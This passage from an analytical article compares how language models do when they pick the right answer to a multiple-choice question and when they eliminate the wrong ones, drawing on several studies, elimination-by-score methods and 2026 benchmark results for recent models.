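Since $b$ cannot be larger than the smaller of $p$ and $e$, agreement cannot exceed $1 - |p - e|$. Here the limit is $1 - (0.937 - 0.853) = 91.6\%$. If the two strategies made their mistakes independently, agreement would be

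$$0.937 \times 0.853 + 0.063 \times 0.147 = 80.9\%.$$

The observed agreement of 86.0% is about halfway between these figures. The mistakes overlap more than they would by chance, presumably because some questions are hard under either instruction. But even complete overlap could not have raised agreement to 97.6%, or even to the 93.3% found between two runs of elimination. On this dataset, the comparison with self-consistency therefore adds little to the finding that GPT-3.5 is worse at eliminating.

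A better test uses two strategies that are about equally accurate. On Social IQa without chain of thought, GPT-3.5 scored 83.8% at picking and 82.0% at eliminating, so the two strategies could have agreed on up to 98.2% of questions. They agreed on only 80.7%, although repeated runs of the same strategy agreed on 97.0% for picking and 91.6% for eliminating. Solving the formula for $b$ gives the following breakdown of both cases.

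| Outcome | CommonsenseQA, chain of thought | Social IQa, no reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 82.5% | 73.2% |
| Only picking right | 11.2% | 10.6% |
| Only eliminating right | 2.8% | 8.8% |
| Both wrong | 3.5% | 7.4% |

These shares are approximate. An accuracy of 93.7% on 500 questions would mean 468.5 correct answers, so the totals may leave out a few unreadable replies.

On Social IQa, the model named the same option as both correct and incorrect on 19.3% of questions. Neither the small difference in accuracy nor the variation between runs explains this. The claim of inconsistency is therefore sound, and this result supports it far better than the CommonsenseQA result does.

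Balepur and colleagues suggest using agreement between the strategies as a sign of confidence. On CommonsenseQA, picking was right on about 96% of the questions where the strategies agreed, little better than its overall 93.7%, and on 80% of those where they disagreed. Agreement would have been a more useful signal on Social IQa, where picking was right 91% of the time when the strategies agreed and 55% when they disagreed. The disagreements made up a fifth of the Social IQa questions, and finding them would have taken one extra prompt.

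### Repeated elimination

When a question has more than two options, a model can eliminate them one at a time until one is left. Balepur and colleagues tried this with LLaMA-2 on the full versions of CommonsenseQA and ARC. Each elimination took a separate prompt, so the model had no record of which options it had rejected or why. The table shows results for LLaMA-2 70B with chain of thought on CommonsenseQA's five-option questions.

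| Options before the step | Right option kept at this step | Right option kept if the model guessed | Right option still present afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 94.0% | 80.0% | 94.0% |
| 4 | 91.9% | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| 3 | 88.0% | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| 2 | 78.7% | 50.0% | 59.8% |

The figures in the last column come from the paper. The caption calls them single-step accuracies, but they match the paper's other results only if they are cumulative. The second column is each cumulative figure divided by the one above it.

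The model did much better than guessing at every step, but the right option remained after all four eliminations on only 59.8% of questions. When the model picked directly from the five options, it was right on 78.2%. Random elimination would have left the right option $0.8 \times 0.75 \times 0.667 \times 0.5 = 20\%$ of the time, the same as a random pick. LLaMA-2 13B without reasoning ended with the right option on only 5.6% of questions, because it kept eliminating right answers that it could identify.

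Stopping early and then picking from the remaining options was less costly. Accuracy was 77.4% after one elimination, 71.0% after two and 66.2% after three. When the right option had survived, picking did become more accurate, rising from 78% with five options to 87% with two. Some of that rise may only mean that the right option survived more often on easy questions. Eliminating pays off if

$$s \times a' > a,$$

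where $s$ is the share of questions on which the right option survives, $a'$ is the accuracy of picking on those questions afterwards and $a$ is the accuracy of picking at the start. After one elimination, the left side was $0.940 \times 0.823 = 0.774$ and the right side was 0.782, so the model almost broke even.

### Elimination by score

*PoE* (Ma and Du, 2023) eliminates options without asking the model to refute them. The model first scores every option as a possible answer. A program then discards the options that score below the average, replaces their text with a placeholder, and has the model score the remaining ones again.

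On a two-option question, this method always gives the same answer as the model's direct choice. If the probabilities of the options are $a$ and $1-a$ and the first is larger, the average is one half, so the method eliminates the second option and the first becomes the answer. Balepur and colleagues left such methods out of their comparison for this reason. With more options, the most probable option still cannot be below the average, so it always survives the first round. The method can change the answer only in the second round, when the model compares fewer options.

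That second round helped with some tasks. Ma and Du tested FLAN-T5-XL, a Google model with 3 billion parameters, and compared their method with a single round of scoring in which the model saw all the options. In a follow-up on eight further tasks, elimination raised accuracy by 7 to 19 points on the four that mainly required logic and lowered it by 2 to 6 points on the four that relied on common sense or social knowledge. Ma and Du suggest that logic is a general skill, while common sense depends on specific facts that a model may lack.

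The pattern held less well when ChatGPT made the final choice. Accuracy on a task about combining concepts fell by 12.8 points, whereas it had risen by 12 points with the smaller model. The biggest gain, from 4.8% to 50.4% on questions about coloured objects, may have little to do with elimination. The much smaller model had scored 53.8% on those questions without elimination, so ChatGPT's 4.8% looks like a failure to read its answers correctly.

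Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Option-ID Based Elimination For Multiple Choice Questions*, use the probabilities a model gives to the option letters to decide which options to eliminate. Models tend to favour certain letters whatever the options are, so the method first divides each letter's probability by an estimate of that preference. It then discards the options whose log-probability is below average and has the model choose again. Averaged over six models, accuracy rose from 69.6% to 75.9% on arithmetic questions with seven options, and from 46.3% to 48.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder, ten-option version of the MMLU exam questions. On a dataset with three options, the gain was less than one point.

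Eliminating options by score can improve accuracy, mainly when there are many to eliminate. It does not test whether a model can explain why an option is wrong, because the model only judges how good each option is.

### Training data or negation?

Balepur and colleagues speculate that the models' training texts contain many explanations of right answers and few of wrong ones. A model that has mostly seen right answers after multiple-choice questions will tend to give one regardless of the instruction, as LLaMA-2 13B did when it labelled the right option "incorrect".

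Zhu and colleagues found the same tendency in newer models. They changed the last line of the prompt from "Answer:" to "Incorrect Option:" and again used the probabilities of the letters, so the result could not depend on how a program extracted an answer from text. The table shows the percentage correct for four ways of answering.

| Questions and model | Direct choice | Elimination by score | Naming incorrect options, several at once | Naming incorrect options, one at a time |
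|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, Gemma-3-12B | 64.4 | 69.4 | 46.5 | 30.9 |
| Arithmetic, Qwen2.5-14B | 79.0 | 85.3 | 64.7 | 40.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, Gemma-3-12B | 43.0 | 45.5 | 26.5 | 12.3 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 53.6 | 33.6 | 28.8 |

The second column shows that these models had useful information about which options were unlikely, but they failed to use it when prompted directly for an incorrect option. Removing one option at a time worked even less well, as expected if errors accumulate. Zhu and colleagues also blame training that consists mostly of correct answers, but neither they nor Balepur and colleagues examined any training data. The prompts in this experiment contained no worked examples, so only those two words indicated the change of task.

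The other explanation is negation. Balepur and colleagues cite earlier evidence that models reason poorly about negated statements, and they see elimination as a negated form of reasoning. They found that many misaligned rationales came from questions that already contained a "not", such as one asking what Grace would not do. To eliminate an option there, a model has to find something Grace would do, which amounts to a double negative.

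Negated questions also caused many of the misaligned rationales when the models were picking right answers, so the effect of negation is not specific to elimination. The paper does not give separate accuracies for questions with and without a "not", so it is unclear how much of the overall gap negation explains.

Under both explanations, a model will sometimes give the right answer when asked for a wrong one. Rewording the instruction could help distinguish them. If the word "incorrect" is the problem, models should do better with an instruction that contains no negation, such as "name the option to cross out". If models lack practice at eliminating options, the new wording should make little difference, but training on good refutations should help. Balepur and colleagues recommend such training but did not try it.

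### Models of 2025 and 2026

Balepur and colleagues could not afford to test GPT-4, but predicted that a smaller gap for that model would support their view that elimination becomes easier for more capable models. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tests 31 newer models, including several that reason at length before they answer. It uses 1,000 questions each from ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a collection of graduate-level questions.

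For elimination, the model lists every option it considers wrong. It receives a share of a point for each wrong option listed, up to one point for all of them, and nothing if the list includes the right option. A model that listed every option except the one it would have picked would receive a full point when its pick was right and nothing when it was wrong, so its elimination score would equal its accuracy at picking the right option. A score below that accuracy means that the model did worse than if it had followed this rule.

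On MMLU, 30 of the 31 models scored lower at elimination. The exception, Kimi-K2 Thinking, scored only 0.2 points higher. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Model | Accuracy at picking | Elimination score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5 | 93.8% | 92.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 91.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 90.3% | 87.6% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 86.1% | 73.1% |
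| Qwen3-80B Thinking | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-80B Instruct | 84.4% | 74.4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75.4% | 14.2% |

The Qwen models give the clearest evidence that extended reasoning helps. Each Thinking model reasons before it answers, while the Instruct model of the same size does not. The gap between picking and eliminating was 13.0 points for the large Instruct model and 2.7 for the large Thinking model. For the smaller pair, it was 10.0 and 2.0. Alibaba also trained the two versions differently, so reasoning time may not be the whole cause.

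The strongest models had almost no gap, and GPT-5's 1.3-point gap could be due to chance, since it comes from one run on 1,000 questions. Llama 3.1 70B had a different problem from the small models of 2023. It rarely eliminated any options, so it earned few points even when it made no mistakes.

On SuperGPQA, several models scored higher at eliminating wrong answers than at picking the right one. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, had an elimination score of 58.2% and an accuracy of 42.7%. The difference reflects the partial credit given for elimination. A model that cannot find the right answer to a hard question may still earn some credit by recognising some of the wrong ones.

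*Check The Scoreboard* also examined whether models eliminated the option they had picked in the ordinary test. Within a family, larger models and models with extended reasoning usually contradicted themselves less. Balepur and colleagues' prediction therefore seems right for choosing which options to reject. The score did not measure the quality of the refutations, because it counted only the list of rejected options, which the model had to give before its explanation.

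Results for models that interpret images are less encouraging. In *Investigating Length Bias and Robustness in LVLMs for Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Atabuzzaman, Alomari and Thomas (2026) studied questions that ask a model to match a photograph, such as one of a bird or a car, with one of four descriptions. Models tend to choose longer descriptions, even ones that do not fit the picture. As one remedy, the researchers had models identify and discard the incorrect options. They report that this and their other remedies brought partial improvements, but none reduced the bias enough for practical use.
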